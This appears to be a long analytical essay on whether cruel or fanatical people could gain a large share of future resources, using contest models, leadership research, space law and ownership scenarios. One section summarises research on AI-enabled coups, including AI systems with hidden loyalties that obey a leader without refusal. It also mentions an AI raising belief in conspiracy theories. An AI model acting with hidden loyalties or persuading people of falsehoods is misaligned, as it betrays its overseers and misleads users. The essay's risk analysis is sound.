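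Althaus and co-authors reply that terrorists wouldn't need to invent the technology. They could steal it, or adapt what more careful people had made. The Nazis built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming humble about their ideologies. This seems decisive against the first part of Yudkowsky's argument. The second part could still be true, because deeper reflection might soften a fanatic's values even if he had stolen the technology, though he would have to ask for that reflection.

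In a podcast interview, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that some people would want an AI to promote their religion, not to help them question it. He also saw no reason to assume that a head of state with terrible values would become nice after growing rich, powerful or even superhuman.

Some fanatics may be open to persuasion. Althaus and co-authors suggest telling them that if they are right, more knowledge can only confirm it. People do leave fanatical movements after honest argument. Derek Black, whose father had been a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, publicly renounced white nationalism in 2013 after years of conversations with fellow students, some over Sabbath dinners. But Black was young and had friends willing to argue for years, advantages an ageing dictator is unlikely to have.

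### Conversations with AI

AI systems can already change some stubborn beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then had a short written conversation with each participant, in which it either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. The counterarguments lowered belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. About a quarter of the believers were no longer confident that the theory was true. Belief fell even among people who called the theory important to their worldview.

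This result is striking because many psychologists had thought that such people were nearly immune to evidence. Follow-up experiments suggest that the facts caused most of the drop in belief. The conversations still lowered belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, but had little effect when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using evidence.

Even so, roughly three-quarters of the believers leaned towards their theory afterwards. Everyone in the study had also agreed to take part and read what the AI wrote, which a committed fanatic might refuse to do. And most of the theories made factual claims, for instance about who killed President Kennedy. Evidence can't refute a moral belief, such as the belief that apostates deserve to die, in the same way.

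In a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI that argued for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as one that argued against them lowered it. Powerful people will probably choose their own AI advisers. A fanatic among them could choose one that agreed with him, and might then hear fewer counterarguments than people who needed them less.

### The people who don't change

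If every fanatic had the same 10% chance of giving up their views each decade, nearly all would have done so after 500 years. But if 100 out of 1,000 fanatics would never change, and only the other 900 had this 10% chance, about 105 would still be fanatics after 500 years.

| Years | Changeable fanatics left | Unchangeable fanatics left | Unchangeable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
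| 100 | 314 | 100 | 24% |
| 200 | 109 | 100 | 48% |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 95% |

Suppose argument reduces the number of fanatics by almost 90%. Nearly all of those who remain would be people whom argument can't reach, so anyone who judged by the rapid early progress would be too optimistic about the rest. The same thing could happen with therapy, education or greater wealth, because people who respond to a remedy leave the group.

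A large average improvement might also have little effect on who wants the surplus. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 would sometimes pay a little money to hurt a stranger. Another 10 have an unbounded desire for other people's suffering, and 90 have unbounded desires of other kinds. Suppose abundance and reflection remove the desire to hurt others from 2,500 of the mildly spiteful people, but from only two of the 10 extreme ones. The number of people willing to hurt others would fall by more than 80%, but the cruel share of those who always want more resources would fall only from 10% (10 of 100) to about 8% (8 of 98).

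## Whether ruthlessness wins contests for resources

People who still want to be cruel to others or coerce them, even after becoming wealthy and reflecting on what they want, need resources to do so. They might get those resources by fighting, by rising to the top of a company or state, or by frightening others into giving in. Ruthlessness looks like an advantage in all three cases, since a ruthless person can do anything a scrupulous person can, and can also lie, betray allies and kill.

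### More options than everyone else

Having more options can hurt an actor, because people respond to what they think he might do. Traders who know that a merchant is willing to cheat may refuse to deal with him, even when he would have found it more profitable to be honest. If other people's behaviour stayed the same, extra options could never hurt him, because he could ignore them.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy any strategy that works. A utilitarian and a machine that only wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them. The same would be true of a sadist. If every group copied the best strategy, each would keep roughly the share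 of resources it started with.

Carlsmith suspects that the assumption is false in important ways. People with moral rules won't copy a strategy that requires betrayal or slavery. They may also have frail people to protect, or want to stop and think while others race ahead. His most extreme example is a "locust", an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which would be absurd for anyone who wanted to use the galaxy. Two ordinary rivals could agree to avoid such waste, but a locust would have nothing to gain from the agreement.

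Unlike a locust, a sadist spends some of his resources on tormenting people instead of on growth, so one who indulges himself early should fall behind. When an audience member suggested that different values could coexist as long as there were no locusts, Carlsmith raised sadists as a separate problem and said that they are "not necessarily competitive". A sadist who put off all his cruelty until the contest was over would avoid this handicap, and he might look like everyone else until then.

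### A model of a contest

Economists often assume that each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total effort. If a defender puts in effort x and a challenger puts in effort y, the challenger wins with probability y/(x + y). The prize is worth v to the defender and V to the challenger, measured by the most effort each would make to get it for certain.

Each side wants to maximise the value of the prize times its chance of winning, minus its effort. One more unit of effort adds V·x/(x + y)² to the challenger's expected winnings and costs him one unit, so he stops when the two are equal. The defender does the same with v and y. Solving both conditions gives:

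x = v²V/(v + V)² and y = vV²/(v + V)²

The challenger's chance of winning is therefore V/(v + V).

In the table, the prize is always worth 10 to the defender. A challenger with fewer scruples uses methods the defender won't, so his effort is twice as effective per unit. A challenger with greater desire values the prize at 40 instead of 10.

| Challenger | Defender's effort | Challenger's effort | Challenger's chance |
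|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the defender | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Fewer scruples | 2.2 | 2.2 | 67% |
| Greater desire | 1.6 | 6.4 | 80% |
| Both | 1.0 | 4.0 | 89% |

Having fewer scruples makes the challenger's effort more effective but doesn't lead him to try harder. Wanting the prize more leads him to try four times as hard as the defender, who partly gives up. In these examples, wanting the prize more is the bigger advantage, and altruists with unbounded demand could have that advantage too.

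This advantage depends on what the contestants must give up to compete. A very rich defender may not care much about keeping a thousandth galaxy, but if defending it takes only money, he won't much miss what he spends. Greater desire matters more when competing means sacrificing things that remain scarce for the rich, such as their safety, their time or their friends' lives.

The model also leaves out other people. Suppose five defenders would each lose something worth 10 if the challenger with greater desire won. If each hopes the others will do the fighting, together they put in no more effort than one defender would alone, and the challenger still wins 80% of the time. If they act as one side with 50 at stake, his chance falls to 40/90, or 44%. Eight defenders would have to unite to make the contest even against a challenger who also has fewer scruples. Besides fighting back, real people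 can refuse to trade with a ruthless person, warn others about him or punish him later.

### Dark traits and careers

The best evidence on whether ruthless people get ahead comes from companies, where researchers can study many careers at once. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples on psychopathy and leadership. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Only men were more likely to become leaders. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

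There may also be a level of psychopathy that helps leaders most. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that some boldness helps leaders make hard decisions, while too much recklessness and nastiness frightens their staff without motivating them. They also point out that organisations don't seem to be screening out men with psychopathic tendencies.

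Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and promotion can make very high levels of the trait much more common among leaders. Suppose the trait had a correlation of only 0.1 with whatever gets people promoted, both followed a bell curve, and one person in a thousand reached the top. If 3% of the population had a very high level of the trait, that share would double to about 6% among people at the top, though most leaders would still be fairly normal.

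*Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, but that their extraversion could explain this, so selfishness may not be what gets them promoted. It also found that narcissists were no better or worse at leading than other people.

Most studies measure personality and power at the same time, so they can't show whether nasty people gain power or power makes people nasty. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using personality questionnaires that people had filled in as students. The researchers contacted them about 14 years later and measured their power at work, based on their rank and their influence over decisions.

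In the first study, of 457 people, selfish and quarrelsome students had not gained significantly more power than kind ones. The standardised effect was 0.045 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The second study, which used ratings from 214 participants and 540 of their co-workers, found an effect of 0.02. Extraverts gained more power in both studies, with effects of about 0.25. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with an aggressive culture.

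The co-workers' ratings suggest why. People who intimidated others tended to have more power, but so did people who were generous, built alliances or were good at their jobs. Disagreeable people were more intimidating, which went with more power (+0.11), but less generous, which went with less (−0.16), so the two effects roughly cancelled out. This is consistent with ruthless people winning some contests but losing allies.

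Nasty people seem to reach powerful positions as often as nice people do, which is only partly reassuring. Anderson and colleagues note that if hierarchies worked well, nasty people would end up at the bottom, because they do so much damage when in charge.

The studies also provide little evidence about potential tyrants. The participants were American graduates, and people competing for power in an office can't have their rivals killed. If 3% of the participants had very dark traits, the two studies would include only about 20 such people. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, though he suspected that disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep the allies they need.

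Althaus and Baumann suspect that people with dark traits are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because many of them are obsessed with power. The contest model supports this explanation, since people who want power more will try harder to get it. But Anderson's results suggest that in ordinary workplaces the extra effort mostly doesn't gain them more power.

### When cruelty helps people rise

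The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that some political systems reward bad character. In *Why the Worst Get on Top* (1944), he argued that a would-be dictator needs a large group of followers who think alike. Hayek expected the dictator to recruit people with crude tastes first, then gullible people with no firm convictions. The dictator would unite them through hatred of an enemy, because people agree on that more easily than on a constructive goal.

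Once the dictator has power, somebody has to run the secret police and the camps. Decent people avoid such jobs, so, Hayek writes, "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power." He cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought the people in charge of such a state would be about as likely to dislike power as a tender-hearted person would be to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

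Later history counts against Hayek's forecast that economic planning would lead to dictatorship. Britain nationalised its coal, railways and steel after 1945 and kept its elections. His view that educated people are less likely to unite behind a simple creed also looks doubtful, since students and lawyers were prominent in many fanatical movements. The argument about promotion is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on economics. Any organisation that needs cruel work done will tend to promote people who are willing to do it. There are exceptions, such as the Soviet Communist Party's eventual promotion of Gorbachev, who let its empire go with relatively little violence.

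In small groups, ruthlessness can be a disadvantage. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that humans, like chimpanzees, are inclined to form hierarchies, but that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay roughly equal because they unite against bullies, not because they lack ambition. Members watch for anyone who tries to dominate the rest. They may criticise him, then ostracise or expel him, and in serious cases they kill him. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* adds ridicule, disobedience and desertion to these sanctions.

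Such coalitions depend on gossip, which lets people share what they know about someone who behaves well in public. According to Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, hunting weapons also helped, because a weak man with a spear could kill a strong one from a distance. The band also has to be nearly unanimous, or the bully's friends may defend him and start a worse fight.

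Boehm's account of prehistory is partly guesswork based on living foragers and apes, because political habits leave few physical traces. But living foragers show that people can control bullies without police or courts. They also show that this control is fragile. Chiefs can emerge quickly once people settle in one place and stop insisting on equality, partly because good leaders are useful to everyone. A ruler with an army and informers can then stop his subjects from uniting against him.

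### Fanatical states

Fanatics have often been good at seizing power. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of Iran's 1979 revolution took it by force. Hitler's coup attempt failed in 1923, and he later gained power through elections, legal manoeuvres and terror. Fanatics may be willing to die for the cause, and their shared beliefs can help them trust each other while their opponents hesitate. However, these examples are famous successes, and a fair estimate of how much fanaticism helps would also have to include the many fanatical uprisings that fail.

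Once in power, fanatics don't have to worry about losing the next election, so they can pursue long-term goals. North Korea's rulers, for example, spent decades developing nuclear weapons while many of their people went hungry. But unelected rulers aren't always patient. Hitler gambled repeatedly, and Mao tried to industrialise China within a few years.

Fanatical states also tend to put military strength first. Da Silva (2022) found that full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian states do. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its military, but its economy produces only about $30 billion a year, so this is roughly $7.5 billion. If the United States spends 3% of a $28 trillion economy, it spends $840 billion, more than 100 times as much.

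Dogma is one reason such countries stay poor. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, officials risked punishment if they questioned the reported harvest figures, and their silence made the famine worse. Nazi ideologues attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and the regime drove out many of Germany's best scientists, some of whom helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Even a regime that forbids people to leave, as North Korea does, can't easily make them think freely about some subjects and not others.

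Dictators sometimes suspend their dogma where it would harm them most. Stalin let a favourite agronomist wreck Soviet genetics. But in 1949, officials called off a conference that was going to condemn modern physics, reportedly because the scientists working on the Soviet bomb needed that physics.

Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, because they tend to regard one another as enemies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for less than two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor then brought a reluctant United States into the war. Liberal democracies now produce roughly three-quarters of the world's output. Iran, North Korea and Taliban-ruled Afghanistan, probably the clearest recent examples of fanatical government, account for about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its output.

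The record of wars does not clearly show that democracies win more often than dictatorships. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three-quarters of their wars since the early nineteenth century, a higher share than dictatorships had. Alexander Downes (2009) re-examined the data, counting draws and treating states that joined a war later as a separate group, and found no reliable advantage for democracies. The Second World War is also weak evidence that good values win, since most of the German soldiers who died were fighting Stalin's army.

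Carlsmith warns that roughly a century of liberal success is a small sample for judging all possible forms of government, which is a good reason not to assume that liberal states will always win. Still, fanatical states have had large handicaps, and their lack of scruples has gained them less than one might expect. Even Nazi Germany and imperial Japan got little advantage from their horrific human experiments. Fanatics currently look much more likely to keep a small territory than to conquer the world.

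### Threats and promises

A cruel person may also gain resources without winning a fight, by threatening to do something terrible unless others hand them over. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are probably more willing than others to make threats. They cite a study in which people with higher dark triad scores more often used "hard tactics" at work, such as threatening punishment. This is only weak support, because threatening a colleague is very different from threatening a planet.

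If a victim refuses to pay, carrying out the threat won't get an ordinary blackmailer the money and may leave him much worse off. Victims who understand this may refuse, expecting him not to follow through. A sadist's threat is easier to believe because he would enjoy carrying it out.

A sadist's enjoyment of harm also makes his promises harder to believe. A blackmailer has to promise not to hurt a victim who pays, but a sadist would still enjoy hurting that victim. If the harm would cost the victim 100, the victim should pay at most 100 times the amount by which paying reduces the chance of harm.

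| Who makes the threat | Chance of harm after refusal | Chance of harm after payment | Most the victim should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer who dislikes violence | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Sadist | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Fanatic who punishes only defiance | 90% | 10% | 80 |

In this example, the sadist is much more dangerous than the bluffer but can extract no more. The fanatic can extract far more because he hates disobedience and leaves people alone when they submit. A sadist could extract more by controlling himself to some degree. If he wanted to collect from many victims over the years, he would have a reason to keep his promises to the first ones.

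People who would never carry out a threat can profit from the cruelty of those who would. Suppose victims would lose 100 if a threat were carried out, one in ten people who make it are sincere, and victims can't tell which. It then makes sense to pay any of them up to 10, so the nine bluffers collect as much as the sincere one. But this attracts more bluffers, and if only one threat in a hundred were sincere, it would make sense to pay no more than 1.

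Bluffing is difficult when the other side can wait. According to his chief of staff, President Richard Nixon wanted communist leaders to think he might be mad enough to use nuclear weapons to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert so that the Soviet Union would notice, but the Soviets made no visible concessions.

Victims can also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If everyone knows about the policy and believes it, people who make threats only for profit have no reason to make them. The policy does much less to deter someone who would be happy to carry out the threat anyway, and it might even give a retributivist the excuse he wanted. A policy of always giving in would be worse in another way, because it would encourage more people to make threats. The least bad response is probably to stop cruel people from gaining the means to make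 very large threats.

### What could change the balance

New weapons can favour either the strong or the weak. Spears seem to have helped hunter-gatherers control their bullies, whereas nuclear weapons protect weak dictators from stronger neighbours. It is uncertain which side technology would favour in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defenders about an 80% chance of having the advantage, because attackers would have to send weapons over enormous distances. But the commenter added that the most efficient structures in space might be large targets that couldn't dodge.

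Strong defences would make ruthless conquest less rewarding, but they would also help cruel people keep whatever they already had. If the first to arrive could hold a star system with few resources, the main contest would be a race to get there, and people who didn't stop to reflect might do better than more careful ones.

Advanced AI could free dictators from depending on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse to obey. This dependence has limited tyrants throughout history. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

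*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work of these people and would not refuse. The risk could come from the head of an AI company as well as a head of state. The paper's main concerns are AI systems loyal to particular leaders, hidden loyalties built into systems that others trust, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

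If this is right, several constraints on ruthless people would weaken. Disagreeable managers seem to lose power because they treat colleagues badly, but a leader whose staff were machines would have far fewer colleagues to alienate. Fanatical governments drive scientists away or scare them out of disagreeing, but AIs doing the research might not flee. A dictator with machines for staff also wouldn't need cruel subordinates.

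Most people who tried to seize power this way would probably not be sadists or fanatics. Suppose 100 people were at some point able to try, and three of them were cruel. If each cruel person had a 10% chance of trying and each of the others had a 2% chance, cruel people would account for about 13% of the expected attempts. That is more than four times their share of the group, but still a minority. Cruel people would differ from the others more in what they did after succeeding than in how often they tried.

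Davidson and co-authors propose that AI companies and governments agree on rules against using AI for coups, check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and let several independent groups oversee the most capable systems. These measures would help prevent anyone from seizing control, roughly as gossip and shared weapons do in a band of hunter-gatherers. They would work best if people adopted them before anyone had a large lead, since a group that could already seize power would have little reason to agree to them.

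It would be harder for any one group to seize everything in a world where several had comparable AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put the chance of such a world at 74%. But it would not necessarily get rid of cruel rulers. Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, and it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A dictator who could never conquer his neighbours might still rule his own territory for as long as he liked, if he had AI to watch his subjects and guard his borders, and medicine to keep him alive.

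## What share different ownership rules would give them

A cruel person might get a large part of the surplus without winning any fight. Most of it lies in places nobody has reached, so whoever writes the ownership rules will decide what each person starts with and whether they can sell it. In the example below, a sadist in the same population of 1,000 ends up with nothing, a thousandth of everything or a fifth of everything, depending on the rule.

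### Who owns distant resources now

People usually come to own natural resources by occupying them, or by buying or inheriting them from someone who did, with a government recognising the claim. Nobody has occupied anything outside the solar system. The main law on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 117 states had ratified by 2025 (Mak 2025, *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements*). Article II makes space and everything in it "not subject to national appropriation" by claim, use, occupation or any other means (United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs).

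Most lawyers think this also rules out private ownership of a planet or asteroid, but they disagree about whether the materials inside it can be owned, according to The Space Review, an online magazine. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws, and Italy added its own rules on using space resources in 2025. The American law defines a space resource as any non-living resource in space, which could even include land, according to another article in The Space Review.

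The Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States started in 2020, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. Seventy countries had signed by August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026), but the accords create no body to enforce them. China and Russia have not signed. The 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, has fewer than 20 parties, none of them a major space power.

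*Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law, describes an emerging consensus that space mining is lawful if it respects Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Badreddine (2025) is more critical, arguing that the debate has moved far from what newly independent countries wanted when states drafted the treaty.

A UN working group is trying to write non-binding principles on space resources. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, written by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, July 2025), repeats the ban on appropriation but records no common understanding on whether mining breaks it. The draft leaves rules on ownership and the sharing of benefits for later. One phrase, still in brackets, would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources, although starlight is probably what a civilisation spread over many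 stars would want most. According to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026), the group published a new draft in September 2026 and planned six meetings before April 2027.

The same month, President Trump posted a photo of the Moon with the words "The Moon is Ours". Milovanovic (2026) notes in *Trump claims the US owns the moon* that this contradicts the treaty. The post doesn't change the law, but any state can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

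For now, the law in countries such as the United States mainly rewards effort, because whoever mines an asteroid can own what they take out, though nobody can own the asteroid itself. A company with enough machines could therefore carry off a whole asteroid without ever owning it. Freeland and Ahmed list a possible clause against destroying celestial bodies, but states haven't agreed on it.

### One population under four rules

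In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people of equal wealth have to divide everything outside the solar system. Of these, 995 are satiable and already have nearly all they want. The other five, whose aims are unbounded, are an altruist, a collector of galaxies, a man who builds shrines to himself, a woman who wants as many blissful copies of herself as possible, and a sadist.

- **Equal shares that nobody can sell.** Everyone gets 0.1%, including the sadist.
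- **Equal shares that people can sell.** The 995 put almost no value on distant galaxies, so they sell for very little. If the five buyers spend equal amounts, each buys 19.9% and ends up with 20%.
- **Claims in proportion to effort.** The five put in 100 units of effort each and the others put in 1. The total is 5 × 100 + 995 × 1 = 1,495, so each of the five gets 100/1,495, or 6.7%.
- **A majority vote on every use.** The sadist needs 501 votes and has one, so he gets nothing unless 500 other people agree.

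| Rule | Sadist | Other four together | The 995 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no sales | 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Equal shares, sales allowed | 20% | 80% | Almost nothing |
| Effort | 6.7% | 26.8% | 66.6% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | All of it, as the majority decides |

Allowing sales multiplies the sadist's share by 200, although he hasn't robbed or threatened anyone. The sellers don't gain much. If each of the five buyers spent 90% of their wealth on galaxies, the 995 sellers would split four and a half people's wealth, and each would become about 0.45% richer.

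The altruist gets as much as the sadist under all four rules, except that a vote could give the altruist more, but only if the majority likes what the altruist wants to do.

### Which assumptions drive the results

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Rule | Change | Sadist's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed | None | 20% |
| Sales allowed | Half of the 995 refuse to sell | 10% |
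| Sales allowed | The sadist spends ten times as much as each other buyer | 71% |
| Sales allowed | 100 people have unbounded aims, still with one sadist | 1% |
| Sales allowed | Nobody will sell to the sadist | 0.1% |
| Effort | None | 6.7% |
| Effort | The 995 put in 10 units each | 1% |
| Effort | The sadist puts in 1,000 units | 42% |
| Effort | People can sell their claims afterwards | 20% |

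If people can sell their claims, it hardly matters how they got them. The sadist ends up with 20% whether claims are first divided equally or by effort, because the satiable people sell theirs either way. His share is then roughly his spending divided by the total spending of everyone with unbounded aims, so it depends far more on how rich he is and how many others are bidding than on how many satiable people there are.

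Even if wealth started out equal, it would probably not stay that way. Forethought points out that people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, so their wealth grows faster. With returns of 5% a year, someone who reinvested everything would be about 49 times richer after a century than someone who started with the same sum and spent four-fifths of the returns. This could favour altruists, but it would equally favour patient people with any other aim, including sadists.

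The effort rule may also overstate the majority's share. In the contest model described earlier, if five people who valued the prize equally were competing, anyone who valued it less than 80% as much as they did would not compete. The five would then take 20% each. The 995 keep two-thirds under the effort rule only because they are assumed to make an effort that isn't worth it to them.

Decent people might sell galaxies to a sadist because each sale does little harm by itself. Suppose each of the 995 would pay 100 units of money to stop him from owning everything, and proportionately less to stop him from owning part of it. Someone who sells him 0.1% loses the equivalent of 0.1 units, so an offer of 0.2 looks attractive. Once 199 people have accepted, he owns 20%, and each of the 995 is worse off by about 20 units. They would do better to agree in advance not to sell to him, but they would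 have to know who he was and whether another buyer was acting for him.

Voting has a similar weakness. People who hardly care about distant galaxies may not bother to vote, or may sell their votes as cheaply as they would have sold their claims. The sadist would need only 500 votes. The sadist's 0% share therefore depends on a ban on buying votes and on enough people voting no.

### Who else would bid

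Five bidders in 1,000 may be far too few. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess, altruists who are 1 in N of the population are about 10 in N of the people with near-linear preferences. If all the altruists have such preferences themselves, about a tenth of the whole population does, whatever N is:

(1/N) ÷ (10/N) = 1/10

Out of 1,000 people, that would be 100 bidders rather than five, and a single sadist among them would get 1%.

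Very few people today want resources on the scale of galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill think competition could grow later, partly because of the satiation argument and partly because reflection aided by superintelligent AI may lead more people to linear views. More bidders would shrink each sadist's share, but some of the new bidders might also be cruel or fanatical.

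Nobody knows how many would be. If a share c of the population has cruel or fanatical wants, a fraction q of those people have such wants without limit, and a share L of the whole population has unbounded wants of any kind, then with equal wealth and free sales the cruel and fanatical bidders together get:

c × q / L

The table sets L at 10%, as the guess implies.

| Cruel or fanatical share of the population | 1% of them unbounded | 10% unbounded | 50% unbounded |
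|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

In the middle column, cruel and fanatical people are as likely as everyone else to have unbounded wants, so their share of the galaxies equals their share of the population. For sadists, the left-hand column seems more plausible, since watching pain takes time and most spiteful people in experiments did far less damage than they could have. Fanatics could be further to the right, because hatred doesn't require the hater to be present. But many fanatics want only one country or one holy city, and some of those who want the whole world might lose interest in galaxies with nobody to convert.

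Under free sales, a reasonable guess for their combined share is therefore between 0.1% and 10%, more likely in the lower half of that range. This is much less than the 20% in the example, but the estimate would be too low if cruel people were richer than average, or if far fewer than a tenth of people had unbounded wants.

### Why trade helps less with cruel or fanatical people

Trade works best when people want different things. Some may care most about the solar system and others about distant galaxies, some may want resources now and others later, and some may be more willing to take risks. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make such trades easier to find and to make contracts that nobody can break.

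People with linear wants usually have less to offer one another, because none of them has resources to spare. Two of them can still gain from a deal if one project would satisfy both. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie's and Bob's views look more alike, but nobody can worship both gods at once, so each would gain more from a deal with Claudia than with the other. Two rival sects could be in the same position, and each might also want the other not to exist.

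Paying a sadist to stop is possible only if he wants something else nearly as much. Suppose he and the altruist own 20 galaxies each, and he values a galaxy full of suffering at 1. The price of his giving up cruelty depends on how much he values a galaxy of monuments to himself:

| Value of a galaxy of monuments | Galaxies he needs to be equally satisfied | Extra galaxies the altruist must give him |
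|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No deal is possible |

If the sadist values a galaxy of monuments 0.9 times as much as a galaxy of suffering, the altruist can prevent 20 galaxies of suffering by giving him a little over two galaxies. At 0.5, the altruist has to give him everything. At 0, no such deal works, because the sadist would use every extra galaxy to hurt more people. Even a deal that takes only a few galaxies might encourage other people to pretend to be sadists, just as successful extortion encourages bluffing.

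Dividing up territory also doesn't help with fanatics who can't tolerate unbelievers even in another galaxy. If such a fanatic owned 99% of everything, his aim would still be incompatible with the lives of the people in the remaining 1%, so no shared project could satisfy both sides.

Sacred values make this worse, since people who hold them may take an offer of wealth as an insult. But people sometimes give up sacred values under pressure. Forethought describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, which its religion endorsed, after intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. However, the government was much stronger than the church, and neither side could move to another galaxy, as groups in the future might.

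The majority's own sacred values could help here. A person who thinks it wrong to sell victims to a torturer at any price will refuse an offer of 0.2 units. If most of the 995 felt this way, they would solve the problem of small sales without coordinating.

The timing of a bargain could also matter. Forethought notes that an early bargain may satisfy many people with ordinary comforts, whereas people who are already very rich have only their linear wants left to bargain over. Someone who is poor today might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a secure and comfortable life. Such a deal would take few resources and would limit a future sadist, but a future altruist might also accept it and later regret it.

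### The costs of banning sales and relying on votes

A ban on sales keeps the sadist's share at 0.1%, but it keeps the altruist's share there too. Nearly everything stays with people who don't much care what happens to it. They might leave most galaxies empty, which would waste a chance to create a lot of good but at least wouldn't hurt anyone.

Some of the lost bargains could have prevented suffering. Forethought gives the example of digital beings (minds that run on computers). If most people cared little about the welfare of these beings but could improve it cheaply, a concerned minority could pay the majority to do so. A government could try to preserve such deals by banning only the sale of galaxies and still letting people pay owners to use their galaxies differently. But then the sadist could pay owners to be cruel, so the ban would achieve very little.

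Majority votes can stop harmless projects as easily as cruel ones. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things only a minority values. If most voters found the altruist's strange, blissful minds repulsive, they might ban them for the same reason they banned torture. People may also vote to show which side they are on, without thinking much about the decision.

Voting is most dangerous when the majority is cruel. If 501 of the 1,000 people were fanatics, equal shares that couldn't be sold would give them 50.1% of the galaxies, while majority rule would give them control of all of them. Voting also requires almost no sacrifice. In the survey on endless punishment, people who agreed that we should create a hell might not give up their own resources to build it, but a movement that persuaded a majority to vote for it could use everyone's resources.

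A narrower rule could avoid several of these drawbacks. People could own and sell galaxies freely, but a constitution that a simple majority couldn't change would forbid hurting unwilling victims anywhere. The altruist could still buy a fifth of everything, and the collector and the shrine-builder could carry on as before. The sadist could buy a fifth too, but he couldn't legally use it for what he wanted most, so he would have less reason to bid. Unlike a ban on sales, enforcing this rule would require somebody to find out what he was doing in his galaxies and be able to stop him.

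## Whether a small cruel share could outweigh a benign majority's

If people could freely buy and sell the surplus, cruel and fanatical people might end up with between 0.1% and 10% of it. Whether such a small share could make the future bad overall depends on how much harm they did with it and how much good everyone else did with the rest. It also depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree.

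### The break-even share

Suppose cruel people own a share m of all resources, and the benign majority owns the other 1 − m. Each unit of the majority's resources does an amount g of good, averaged over everything they own. Each unit of the cruel people's resources does an amount k of harm. The value of the whole future, per unit of resources, is:

V = (1 − m)·g − m·k

This total is zero when:

m = g/(g + k)

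The table gives this break-even share in three cases. When g is 1, the majority puts every unit of resources to the best possible use.

| Good per unit, g | Harm per unit, k | Break-even share, m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | About 1% |

If cruel people and the benign majority each do as much as they can with their resources, and suffering and happiness count equally, cruel people need half of all resources to cancel out the good the majority does. They need only 1% if a unit of their resources does 99 times as much harm as a unit of the majority's does good. They also need only about 1% if suffering gets no extra weight but the majority achieves just a hundredth of the good it could. Complacency in the majority could therefore lower the total as much as an unusually terrible form of torture.

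Only the ratio of k to g affects the result. For a cruel share of 0.1% to cancel out the good done by the rest, the harm from each cruel unit would have to be 999 times the good from each benign unit. For a share of 1% the ratio is 99, and for 10% it is 9.

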